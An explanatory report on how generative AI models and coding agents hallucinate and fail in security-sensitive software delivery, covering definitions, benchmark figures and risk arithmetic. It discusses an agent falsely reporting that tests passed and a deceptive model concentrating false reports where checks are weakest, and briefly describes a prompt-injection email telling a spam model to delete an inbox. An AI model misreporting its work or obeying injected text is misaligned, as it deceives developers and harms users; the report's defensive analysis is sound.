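# Hallucination and Reliability Risks of Generative AI in Security-Sensitive Software Delivery

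## How software is delivered and what AI models now do in it

Software delivery means getting a change in a program's source code onto the machines where people use it. A developer writes the change, and a chain of tools called the delivery pipeline then fetches the outside code it depends on, builds it, tests it, searches it for weaknesses, releases it and monitors it as it runs. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of the code, and some also run commands in the pipeline. They make several kinds of mistakes, and the damage depends a good deal on what the code protects and what the tools around it can access.

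Software delivery is security-sensitive when a mistake could give an outsider something valuable or destroy something hard to replace. This includes work on code that handles personal data or secrets, such as passwords, private keys, and the access keys programs use to log in to one another. It also includes work on software that other people install, because one bad release reaches everyone who updates.

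A team that runs a web service with user accounts might ask a model to add password reset. The model writes a function that creates a one-time link, emails it to the account holder and accepts a new password from whoever opens it. It names a package, a ready-made piece of code, to create and check the links. It edits the file that controls the team's automatic testing to include the new function, and changes the database configuration so the service can store pending resets. A competent developer might do all this in an afternoon, but anyone who can guess or steal a valid link can take over the account, and the other three edits affect parts of the system with far more access than a reset page needs.

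### From request to production

The developer who picks up the request works on a copy of the source code, usually on a laptop. The shared copy is kept in a repository, which records each change and its author and is often hosted on a site such as GitHub. The laptop holds the key for sending changes to the repository, and often a login for the company's cloud account and a password for a test database. A developer who publishes packages may also have a publishing key in a settings file. Any program the developer starts can normally read all of these credentials, because it runs with the developer's permissions.

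The password-reset function needs its package, which comes from a package registry, a public store from which anyone can install code by name, without credentials. JavaScript developers mostly use npm and Python developers PyPI. For Python, `pip install` followed by a package name fetches the latest version unless the developer specifies another. Almost anyone can register a name that is still free. A package's code runs when a program loads it, and often during installation too, with access to whatever is on the machine. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, describe how attackers hijacked ua-parser-js, an npm package with 7 million weekly downloads, in 2021 and used it to deliver malware. Some outside code bypasses the registries. A web page can load a JavaScript library straight from a web address, which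 lets whoever controls that address decide what code the page receives.

The developer then sends the change to the repository, typically as a pull request, which is a proposal that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. This triggers continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change. Many teams add continuous delivery or deployment (CD), which automates the release as well, and the combination is called CI/CD. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, lists the typical stages as build, test, package and deploy.

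A CI service such as GitHub Actions follows a workflow, a list of tasks in a configuration file stored in the repository with the code. The service starts a machine, installs the packages, compiles the program and runs the tests. Because many teams need the same tasks, workflows use plugins that other people have written. As Li and Gao explain, one line in the file identifies a plugin by its GitHub account, repository and version, in the form `user/repo@ref`, and the CI service fetches and runs whatever code it finds there. The version can be a commit hash, which identifies the exact contents. It can also be a tag or branch name, which someone can delete and reuse for different code.

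The CI machine's credentials depend on the job. A job that only runs tests may need only permission to read the repository. A job that releases software needs a key to publish the finished package or to change the company's cloud account. Careless teams give every job the same credentials. In *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments* (2023), the US security agencies NSA and CISA called these environments attractive targets for malicious actors, based on a rising number of compromises. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Release Guidelines to Secure CI/CD Environments*, stored secrets are a large part of the attraction because pipelines use private keys and passwords to prove their identity to other systems, and an attacker who obtains them can impersonate the pipeline.

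Scanners usually run in the same pipeline. Some compare the program's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities, and others look for passwords left in the code. Static analysis searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. A typical pattern is a database query that the program builds by inserting a user's input directly into a string, which lets the user add their own commands. Scanners commonly label their findings with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness. The query above is an example of CWE-89, SQL injection. The team's new feature could have CWE-640, a weak mechanism for recovering a forgotten password.

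Nathan Hamiel, director of research at the security firm Kudelski Security, said on Facets.cloud's *AI x DevOps* podcast that a scanner needs to read the source code and little else. Hamiel considers scanners relatively low risk as long as they have no special permissions, take no actions of their own and cannot access encryption keys or cloud secrets. For any AI tool, Hamiel advises asking what could go wrong and what the impact would be. The answers vary a lot between steps of the pipeline.

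Many teams manage their servers through infrastructure as code. They keep files that describe the servers, networks, databases and permissions that should exist, and a tool such as Terraform compares those files with what currently exists and creates, changes or deletes resources until the two match. A new database setting, for example, goes into such a file. The tool can print a plan of its changes before making them, and reading that plan matters because some changes require deleting a resource and building a new one. The tool needs a cloud credential with very broad permissions, often enough to delete the database that holds every customer's account.

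Once the new version is live, monitoring software collects error counts, response times and logs, and alerts an engineer if the numbers look wrong. The engineer can roll back, which means putting the previous version back in place. This is often quick, but it does not restore a deleted table or recall an email that went out with a working reset link. The people and tools that do this work hold production credentials, which let them restart services, change settings and, in many companies, read the live data. Logs can also be sensitive if the program writes email addresses or reset links into them.

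### How a language model produces code

A language model works with tokens, chunks of text that are often a few characters long. Given the text so far, which includes the request and any files that come with it, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software around the model then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the program is complete. The temperature $T$ controls how often it draws a less probable token. Suppose the function needs a package and, at $T = 1$, the model gives 60% to the first token of one name, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. About four runs in ten will then choose the second or third name. At $T = 0.5$ the first name's share rises to about 78%. The same prompt can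 produce quite different programs because the rest of the code follows the conventions of whichever package was drawn. Always taking the most probable token removes the random draw, but the output can still vary because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. The model generates package names by the same process as the rest of the program, and that process does not include looking them up in the registry unless the model has a tool for doing so and uses it.

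### Three ways of using a model

In the simplest arrangement, the model only suggests code. A developer describes the password-reset function to a chatbot, reads the answer and pastes it into the program, or accepts a completion in the code editor. A person also types the command that installs the package. Li and Gao assume for their study that developers with little security knowledge may use generated code without verifying that it is safe. Developers were already reusing unsafe code before language models, and earlier research that Li and Gao cite found insecure snippets from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow in millions of Android apps.

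Chatbots remain common among developers. Stack Overflow's annual survey of its users and other technologists, *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 63% of the respondents who use AI use chatbots.

An agent is a language model that runs commands and acts on the results. The model writes a command, a surrounding program executes it, and the output is added to the model's text so that it can write the next one. Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex can all work this way on a developer's machine. If a developer asks for a password reset feature, an agent can write the function, install the package, run the tests, read the error messages, fix the code and edit the workflow file before the developer has looked at any of it. Unless someone has confined the agent, it runs with the developer's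 permissions and can access everything the developer can on that machine. A setting controls how often it stops to ask for approval.

This has become an ordinary way to write software, though surveys disagree on how common it is. Stack Overflow's October figure is 66% of AI users. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 people between May and July, reports that 90% of professional developers use agents at work weekly and 68% daily. These higher numbers deserve some caution because JetBrains sells coding agents, although it weighted its sample to correct for familiarity with its own products. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a smaller poll of 1,100 people in late April, in which only 59% used agents at work at any frequency. Growth over a few weeks can hardly explain a gap that size. More likely, the two companies reached different people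 and asked different questions. Use has still clearly grown from 2025, when the comparable Stack Overflow figure was 31%.

JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that developers said agents had fully written, on average, about 47% of their work code in the previous month. This figure is rough because respondents picked ranges from memory and JetBrains averaged the midpoints, and the shares for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. The answers also varied widely, with about 22% of developers leaving more than four-fifths of their code to agents.

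Most users say they supervise their AI agents. In the April poll, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run fully unsupervised, and 60% said they blocked agents from making system changes without approval. In the larger survey, the most common answer about trust in AI output, given by 48%, was that they trust it when they can easily verify it. Only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions. These answers are self-reported and don't show how closely users read the commands they approve.

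In the third arrangement, the agent runs inside the pipeline or in operations, using the credentials of a CI job or a production system, perhaps with no developer watching. JetBrains' *AI in DevOps* (2026) describes teams adopting this in stages. At first a model reads the logs of a failed build and suggests a cause. Later it proposes fixes and configuration changes, which go through the usual tests and review. Finally, an agent reruns pipelines and opens pull requests unprompted, but it can trigger only the actions that the team has explicitly permitted, the system logs each one, and a person approves anything significant. These limits are a vendor's view of how such a system should work, and a team can build one without them. For the password-reset change, an agent at this stage might apply the new database configuration itself, or respond to an alert that follows it.

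Far fewer teams do this. In the October survey, only 20% said they use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. The share with agents acting on those systems is probably lower, because the 20% also includes engineers who paste error logs into a chatbot. JetBrains found in January 2026 that 78.2% of its respondents used no AI in CI/CD. In its October 2025 survey of organisations, the figure was 73%. The most common reason for not using it was that people saw no clear use or value in it (60%), compared with 36% who distrusted the results and 33% who worried about data privacy.

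A pipeline that doesn't use an AI model can still run code that a model wrote. If an agent on a developer's laptop adds a plugin to the workflow file while setting up tests for password reset, the CI service will fetch that plugin and run it with access to whatever keys the CI job has.

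## What a hallucination is, and how it differs from a bug, a vulnerability and a false report

Almost everyone would agree that the model hallucinated if the GitHub account in that plugin line does not exist. People no longer agree when the account is real but the plugin does the wrong thing, or when it does the right thing but leaks a key. Researchers have called all three cases hallucinations, which makes their published rates hard to compare.

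Some older terms overlap with hallucination. A bug is a defect that makes a program behave differently from what its developers intended. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, and many vulnerabilities exist in programs that behave exactly as intended. A false report is a wrong statement about the work, such as a false claim that the tests passed, and it can occur even when the code is good.

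### Competing definitions

Under the narrowest definition, a code hallucination is a package, function, version, account or web address that the model refers to as if it existed, when it does not. This definition is useful because a program can often check for such hallucinations by looking up the name.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) defines hallucination slightly more broadly, as any code that introduces an entity, property or claim that does not exist or cannot hold. It separates this from ordinary error by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it depends on. A sorting function with a wrong boundary is an error, because the algorithm is real and the repair is small. A program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` is a hallucination, because the module does not exist and debugging cannot create it. The test is less clear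 when a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose. The paper calls this an error if the function could meet some reading of the requirement, and a hallucination if the output attributes behaviour to the function that it lacks.

The extension matters in practice because a lookup misses hallucinations that use only real code. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that were impossible to satisfy. Of the resulting hallucinations, 47% would have failed at installation, import or compilation. Another 43% used only real code and would have run, with the falsehood confined to a comment, a function name or the explanation. Because the requests were impossible, these percentages are weak evidence of the proportions in everyday coding.

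Much of the code literature defines hallucination far more broadly, so that every bug a model writes counts as one. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, describe the typical definition as output that deviates from the intended behaviour, whether the program fails to compile, fails its tests or solves the wrong problem.

The main attempt to define code hallucination clearly is *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 60 papers, 36 on code and 24 surveys of hallucination in ordinary language. Gao and colleagues define a hallucination fairly precisely, as output that looks plausible but relies on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements. Their categories are much looser. "Factuality" includes a call to `np.linear_regression`, which does not exist in NumPy. "Faithfulness" includes writing a bubble sort when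 the user asked for a merge sort, or a slow algorithm where speed was essential. "Compatibility" includes writing to a file without checking that its directory exists. Human programmers often do the last three, and none of them involves fabrication. Gao and colleagues list the difference between a hallucination and a mistake as an open problem, and suggest that only hallucinations are both confident and unfounded. But confidence is a poor way to separate the two, since a model can write an off-by-one error just as fluently as an invented package.

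NIST prefers the word "confabulation", which its 2024 risk profile for generative AI defines as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines "hallucination" in nearly the same way, as a confident answer that isn't true. Both definitions cover prose as well as code, so they include an agent's summary of its own work. They fit less well where a program makes no claim. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains a narrower research sense of "confabulation", in which a model answers without enough knowledge and its answers are arbitrary or contradict one another when someone repeats the question. A model that invents the same package name every time confabulates in NIST's sense, but a detector built on the narrower sense would miss it.

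The newest use extends the word to code with nothing false in it. Rahman and colleagues define a "security hallucination" as a program $P$ that passes every functional test and fails at least one security test:

$$\text{Func}(P) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Sec}(P) = 0$$

"Insecure working code" describes the same thing without implying that the model made something up. Every package, function and comment in such a program may be real and accurate.

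When "hallucination" covers all of these problems, the word no longer helps anyone choose a remedy. A registry lookup can expose a fabricated package but cannot detect a missing permission check. An attacker exploits an invented package name by registering it and waiting for someone to install it, but exploits a missing permission check by finding the running service and sending it a request. A combined "hallucination rate" could fall because models write fewer type errors, even if the share of exploitable programs stays the same.

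### Hard cases

The table applies four of these definitions to cases that come up in ordinary software work.

| Case | Fabricated reference | Departure from intended behaviour | Confident false content | Insecure working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `import jwt`, where the package's name is PyJWT | No | No | No | No |
| A function that a later version removed | Depends on the version | Yes | Yes, if presented as current | No, it fails when run |
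| An invented package name that someone has since registered | Yes when written, no on a later lookup | Depends on the package | Yes | Possibly |
| A password hash without a salt | No | Only if the intention includes security | Only if the output calls it secure | Yes |
| An agent's report of tests it never ran | No, in the code | No, in the code | Yes | No, unless the code is also insecure |

Hallucinations of the kind in the first row are easy to measure wrongly, because Python programs load a library by its import name, which need not match its name on PyPI. For example, `import jwt` loads a library for signed tokens, a reasonable choice for password-reset links, from the package PyJWT. A checker that treats import names as package names can flag this correct code. It can also miss a mistaken `pip install jwt`, which fetches a separate PyPI project called jwt. Dasu and colleagues report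 a worse collision. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models they tested, recommended `pip install pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. The package it described does not exist, and the real pywfm is a 2015 tool for an unrelated machine-learning method.

A function can exist in one version of a library and not in another. Python's standard library had `ssl.wrap_socket`, a function for encrypting a network connection, until version 3.12 removed it, and years of example code still use it. Code can also call a function that was added after the installed version, as in an example from Gao and colleagues where a program calls `torch.compile`, introduced in PyTorch 2.0, on an older version of the library. These are better described as compatibility errors than as fabrications. They usually stop the program with a clear message the first time the line runs, and an outsider cannot register the missing function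 and fill it with malware.

An outsider can make an invented package name real by registering it. Dasu and colleagues call such hallucinations "relative", because they are false now but could become true, unlike an "absolute" one such as a lossless compression method that shrinks every possible file. If a hallucination is defined only by whether the name can be looked up, an invented name stops being one when an attacker registers it, which is also when it becomes dangerous. It makes more sense to ask what supported the name when the model wrote it. In one test, MiniMax-M3 described a non-existent npm package, `@secure-io/sanitize`, as a small Microsoft library for removing harmful code from user-submitted HTML. The claim about Microsoft would still be false if an outsider registered the name.

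The password hash example comes from Rahman and colleagues. A service should store a scrambled form of each password, called a hash. It should also mix in a random value, called a salt, so that identical passwords get different hashes and an attacker cannot use a ready-made table to reverse them. A model that writes `sha256(pw)` has called a real function that returns the right digest and passes its unit test, but the missing salt is a catalogued weakness, CWE-759. If the model adds a comment saying that the function stores passwords securely, Dasu and colleagues' definition would also apply, because the output now includes a false claim. Two functions with identical code can therefore be classified differently because of their comments, even though both are equally vulnerable.

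In the last case, the agent that added password reset finishes by reporting that all the tests pass, although its command log contains no test run. The code may be fine. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. A made-up test result is close to the intrinsic kind, because the agent's input includes the commands it ran and their output. The harm comes when the developer relies on the message and skips the tests.

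### Error, deception and reliability

The false test report could be an error or a deception, and the message alone is not enough to tell which. Coding sessions in the training text often end with a statement that the tests pass, so a model may write one only because it is a likely continuation. In deliberate deception, the system makes the false statement because misleading the reader serves some goal. To look for evidence of this, an investigator could check whether the model's written reasoning shows the true test result, or whether false reports become more common when they are rewarded and rarer when someone is watching. In an intermediate case, training has rewarded claims of success and made false ones frequent without producing anything that amounts to a plan to mislead.

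Dasu and colleagues' results illustrate how little a response's wording reveals about whether a hallucination is a sincere error or deception. About 19% of the hallucinations they collected came with a warning that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, followed by the code anyway, which is hardly concealment. Another 66% carried no caveat, which is consistent with either sincere error or deception. These shares are approximate because the AI judge that sorted the responses agreed with a human on this point only 67% of the time.

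The distinction affects how reliable a measured rate is. Errors occur wherever the model is weak, so a good sample of tasks should reveal them. A deceptive system would make false reports where checks are weakest, so a closely watched test could understate the rate in ordinary use.

Reliability is a separate property, meaning correct behaviour over repeated use under stated conditions. It belongs to a whole system at least as much as to a model. If a system completes each task correctly with probability $p$, and failures are independent, it completes $n$ tasks in a row with probability $p^n$. At 99% per task, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. Failures in generated code are often not independent, because the same request tends to produce the same flaw. Running the model again then gives little protection.

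A system can be unreliable without stating anything false. In Dasu and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate, 23%, but on 8 of 91 perfectly solvable tasks it used its entire output allowance on reasoning and never answered. They classify an empty response as a form of hallucination, "degenerate output", which makes the term too broad to be useful. Conversely, a model that sometimes invents package names can be part of a reliable system if a check blocks every invented name and makes the model try again.

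### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer the best-known explanation of why models generate false statements instead of answering "I don't know". It has two parts, each covering a different stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. One might expect perfect training data to produce a model that makes no false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that it generally would not, by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the easier-looking task of recognising them. Divide all plausible outputs into a set of valid ones, $V$, and a set of errors, $E$. Then build a quiz in which half the items are valid outputs from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz: mark an item "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and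 "error" otherwise. The share of items it gets wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"), puts a floor under the share of false outputs it generates:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

This is because both kinds of quiz mistake mean that the model assigns probability to errors. If the model marks an error "valid", it must assign that error a probability above $1/|E|$. If it marks valid items "error", it assigns each of them very little probability. But a well-fitted model puts about as much total probability below that threshold as the training data does, and there are too few valid items to account for all of it, so the rest goes to errors. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model departs from that fit. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining makes $\delta$ small.

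The bound matters when there is no pattern to learn. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, and only one of 365 possible dates is correct. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the fraction that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly.

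Package names fit this account only partly. The closest case in the published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), is invented references to books and articles. Publications usually appear in many places, so the once-only rule predicts few errors, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. The paper suggests that this happens because neural networks store titles less dependably than a database would. Popular packages also appear in many files, and the same explanation may well apply to them, though the study did not test this.

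The second stage, post-training, is supposed to correct such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns an average of $p$ points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher expected score however small $p$ is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which models try to fix real software faults and are graded by unit tests. Developers choose models and training methods by such scores, which over time favours models that guess. In one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong more than three-quarters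 of the time and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by declining to answer.

Their repair is to state the price of a mistake in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. Guessing then has a positive expected score only when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

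which simplifies to $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ a mistake costs $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 here, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.) A model with an 80% chance of being right expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. At 60% it expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 costs 1 point per mistake, and 0.9 costs 9.

Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025 with 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%. But with a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised that model's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and improved the other three models' scores as well. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard,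 so they would have done better by never answering.

This account faces several objections, including some from its originators. Users seldom state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to be careful on tests that announce a penalty but keep guessing elsewhere. The scheme also scores answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know", with no room for a hedged answer or a request for more detail.

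Another objection concerns what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 theory by Kalai and Vempala, which this work extends, defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain. Taken literally, that definition would make a package published after the documents were collected a hallucination, while a package its owner has since deleted would still be a fact. The later papers avoid this by leaving the set of errors unspecified, but anyone who applies them to software still has to decide which registry, as of which date, determines whether a package exists.

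For security work, the most serious limit of penalising wrong answers is that a penalty only helps when the grader can recognise a mistake. SWE-bench gives full marks to a patch that passes its unit tests, even if the patch stores passwords without a salt. A larger penalty for wrong answers would not change that patch's score. Better scoring could plausibly reduce fabricated references, but it would need security tests to affect code that works but is insecure.

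### What AA-Omniscience measures

The most widely quoted current figures on guessing come from a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The original version, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* describes it, had 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering, which a language-model agent generated from authoritative sources. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in use since October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

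$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A rate of 50% therefore means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it answered half wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. It does not mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

In early December 2026 the lowest hallucination rates were 4%, for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score (correct answers minus wrong ones), 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. The most accurate model can therefore still guess often when it doesn't know the answer. The third-lowest rate, 8%, was for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and another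 tiny model ranked first with 1% in an earlier Artificial Analysis snapshot, from September. A model can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if that is most of the test.

The benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a coding model for its security, even though it includes programming questions. It tests what a model can recall, whereas a coding agent can look up a package or run the program and read the error. Guessing also does less harm in some programming work. Artificial Analysis argued in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that models should never make up facts but that attempts which might not work can be useful when coding new features. Most importantly, the benchmark consists of direct questions that the model can decline to answer. A developer who requests a password function never asks about salt, so the model is given no question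 to which "I don't know" would be the right reply.

The limited data available supports this. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its hallucination rate was 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the older question set. Yet in Rahman and colleagues' tests, only 8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were insecure, compared with 24% to 60% for the open-weight models. One model isn't enough to show whether the two measures are correlated, but a buyer who had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol for its hallucination rate would have passed over one of the models that produced safer code in that study.

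## Why the same mistake does different damage in different places

If a model invents a package name and a student tries to install it on a spare laptop, the installation usually fails and the student loses a minute. If an attacker has registered that name, running the same command on a company's build machine could give them the keys for publishing software to every customer. The model made the same mistake both times, so its error rate can't explain the difference in damage.

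The argument for looking beyond the model has four premises:

1. A mistake in a model's output does no damage until it takes effect, and a compiler, test, scanner or reviewer may stop it first.
2. A mistake that gets past those checks still does no damage until something sets it off. This could be a customer who enters an unusual value, or an attacker who goes looking for flaws.
3. The damage then depends on what the faulty code can reach and whether anyone can undo the effects.
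4. The model largely determines how often mistakes occur, while the other factors depend mainly on the people and tools around it.

If these premises hold, two teams with the same model and the same error rate can face very different losses. Multiplying the factors gives the expected loss over a period such as a month:

$$L = N \times e \times s \times x \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs and $e$ is the error rate, the share of outputs that contain the mistake. The escape rate $s$ is the share of mistakes that no check catches before they take effect. The chance that someone triggers or exploits an escaped mistake is $x$, and $D$ is the average damage when that happens. The result is an average over many such months, and the damage in any single month may be very different.

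The fourth premise needs a qualification because the kind of mistake a model makes also affects the escape rate. For example, a missing function is easier to catch than a missing permission check. It is therefore better to calculate the loss separately for each kind of mistake and add up the results.

### What each factor depends on

The error rate changes with the task and the information the model receives. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Simon Willison (2025) advises developers who see many invented functions to try another model, paste in a few dozen lines of example code, or choose older libraries. This advice comes from one programmer's experience, not a measurement, but it is plausible because older libraries appear in more of the text that models learn from.

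Hamiel, the Kudelski Security researcher, said on the Facets.cloud podcast that models' performance drops sharply as problems become more complex, but that they make mistakes at every level of complexity, for reasons that seem somewhat random. Human mistakes are easier to anticipate. An employer who knows that people get careless at the end of a 12-hour shift can add a check at that point, but there is no equivalent warning for a model.

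The escape rate depends on whether a mistake shows before it takes effect. If a developer copies a chatbot's password-reset function into a file, the code may go through a compiler, tests, a scanner and a colleague's review before any customer uses it. When an agent runs a command directly on the production database, none of these checks happen first. Some mistakes are also much easier to notice than others. A call to a missing function stops the program, but a password hash without a salt causes no error, and the team may learn of it only after someone has stolen the password table.

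The damage a mistake does once it is released depends largely on whether anyone can gain from it. Nobody has a reason to hunt for wrong date labels on an internal chart, but attackers can exploit password reset links that should expire after an hour and never do. Ordinary customers use their link straight away and won't notice the flaw, while someone who gets into an old mailbox can use a link from last year to take over the account. Attackers also choose their inputs. A flaw that appears for one input in a billion might stay hidden for years in normal use, but an attacker who works out the right input can trigger it at will.

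Damage depends first on permissions. Hamiel described finding a flaw in one AI tool that gave the researchers access to more than a million GitHub repositories, including the ability to write malicious data to customers' environments. The access was that broad because one supplier's tool held access for all its customers. Damage also depends on whether it can be reversed. A team can replace a stolen key in minutes and restore a deleted table in hours if a backup exists, but it cannot make customer records secret again after an attacker has copied them.

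The amount of output also matters, and AI tends to increase it. Rohit Raveendran, a co-founder of Facets.cloud, argued in the same conversation that faster coding will turn occasional vulnerabilities into frequent ones. A team that halves its error rate while tripling its output makes 50% more mistakes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and none of them is a measurement. A company's models produce 10,000 outputs a month, and 3% of them name a package that the model invented. That makes 300 invented names. An attacker has registered 1% of them, and at first the company has no check, so every name reaches the installation command:

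$$10{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 1 \times 0.01 = 3 \text{ hostile installs a month}$$

The company could run these installations in a disposable container, an isolated environment that it deletes after each job, or on a build machine that holds deployment credentials. In this example, a hostile install costs $50 in the container and $500,000 on the build machine. The company could also use a list of approved packages that blocks 99% of hostile installs.

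| Where the install runs | Approved-package list | Hostile installs a month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable container | No | 3 | $150 |
| Disposable container | Yes | 0.03 | $1.50 |
| Build machine with credentials | No | 3 | $1,500,000 |
| Build machine with credentials | Yes | 0.03 | $15,000 |

A better model would help much less than the approved list or the container. Cutting the error rate from 3% to 0.3% would reduce the loss on the unprotected build machine to $150,000, still ten times the loss with the approved list and the original model. To match the container's $150 by improving the model alone, the company would need one that invents a package name in only three outputs per million.

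The other 297 invented names lead to failed installations. If each failure wastes five minutes of a developer's time, the total is about 25 hours a month, or roughly $1,500 at $60 an hour. In the container, this wasted time costs about ten times as much as the attacks, so a company that uses only containers could reasonably treat invented packages as a nuisance.

The $50 figure holds only if the container has no credentials and the company tightly limits its network connections. Hamiel's team has stolen secrets from containers that held sensitive data alongside an agent. Even if a container holds no secrets, an attacker can use its internet access to route attacks on other people through it.

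A team will rarely know all five numbers for its own system, but it can still follow Hamiel's advice to ask what could go wrong and what the impact would be. Hamiel holds that AI risk is always specific to the use, and that the first step is to establish whether the use is high-risk or safety-critical. One of Hamiel's examples is a model that looks for spam in the background. If the model can delete messages, an attacker can send an email telling it to delete everything, and the user may lose the whole inbox. This is a prompt injection, text that an attacker places in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The same attack on a chatbot that answers frequently asked questions does little harm.

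Within a program, Hamiel recommends identifying the critical code paths, where a mistake would do the most damage, and having two people review any AI-written code there. Hamiel admits this is harder than it sounds because a function can become critical later. A developer might ask a model for short random labels for log entries, and the model might reasonably use Python's `random` module, whose output an observer can predict after seeing enough of it. If a colleague later reuses that function to create password-reset links, an attacker may be able to predict other people's links. The code hasn't changed since it passed review, but a weakness that was almost harmless in the logs could now expose every customer's account.

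### Are invented references the least dangerous mistakes?

Willison argues that hallucinations are less dangerous in code than in prose, using the term narrowly and treating other bugs separately. When a developer runs code that calls an invented function, the program stops with an error, and the developer can fix the line or paste the error back into the model. Coding agents often do this by themselves. False statements in prose have no such automatic check, so a reader needs knowledge and patience to find them. Willison sees the real risk in code as mistakes that the compiler or interpreter doesn't catch, particularly because generated code tends to have clear names and convincing comments, which can persuade a reviewer that the logic is right as well. He recommends that developers run and test the code themselves.

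In the formula's terms, Willison claims that invented references have an escape rate close to zero. This is mostly right for functions, but Python looks up a function only when the program reaches the line that calls it, so an invented function in a rarely used error handler can survive many successful runs. Willison's general warning about rarely used branches applies here too.

Krycho's *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly* (2025), a reply from the following week, accepts all this for the sake of argument but draws the opposite lesson. Willison had complained that developers lose confidence in language models after meeting one invented function. Krycho considers that loss of confidence entirely rational, because whether a function exists is among the easiest things to check about a program, and a tool that gets this wrong will surely get subtler things wrong too. Krycho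 adds that "hallucination" is a misleading word because a model works the same way whether it is right or wrong.

The two arguments are compatible because Willison compares the harm from different mistakes, while Krycho asks what an obvious mistake implies about hidden ones. Krycho's inference is sensible for someone who knows nothing else about a tool, but it doesn't establish how closely obvious and hidden errors are linked. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed often on factual questions but wrote relatively few insecure programs, which is a reason not to assume a close link. Automatic correction also weakens the inference, because an agent that repairs its own failed imports before the developer sees the code removes the warning Krycho values without fixing a missing permission check.

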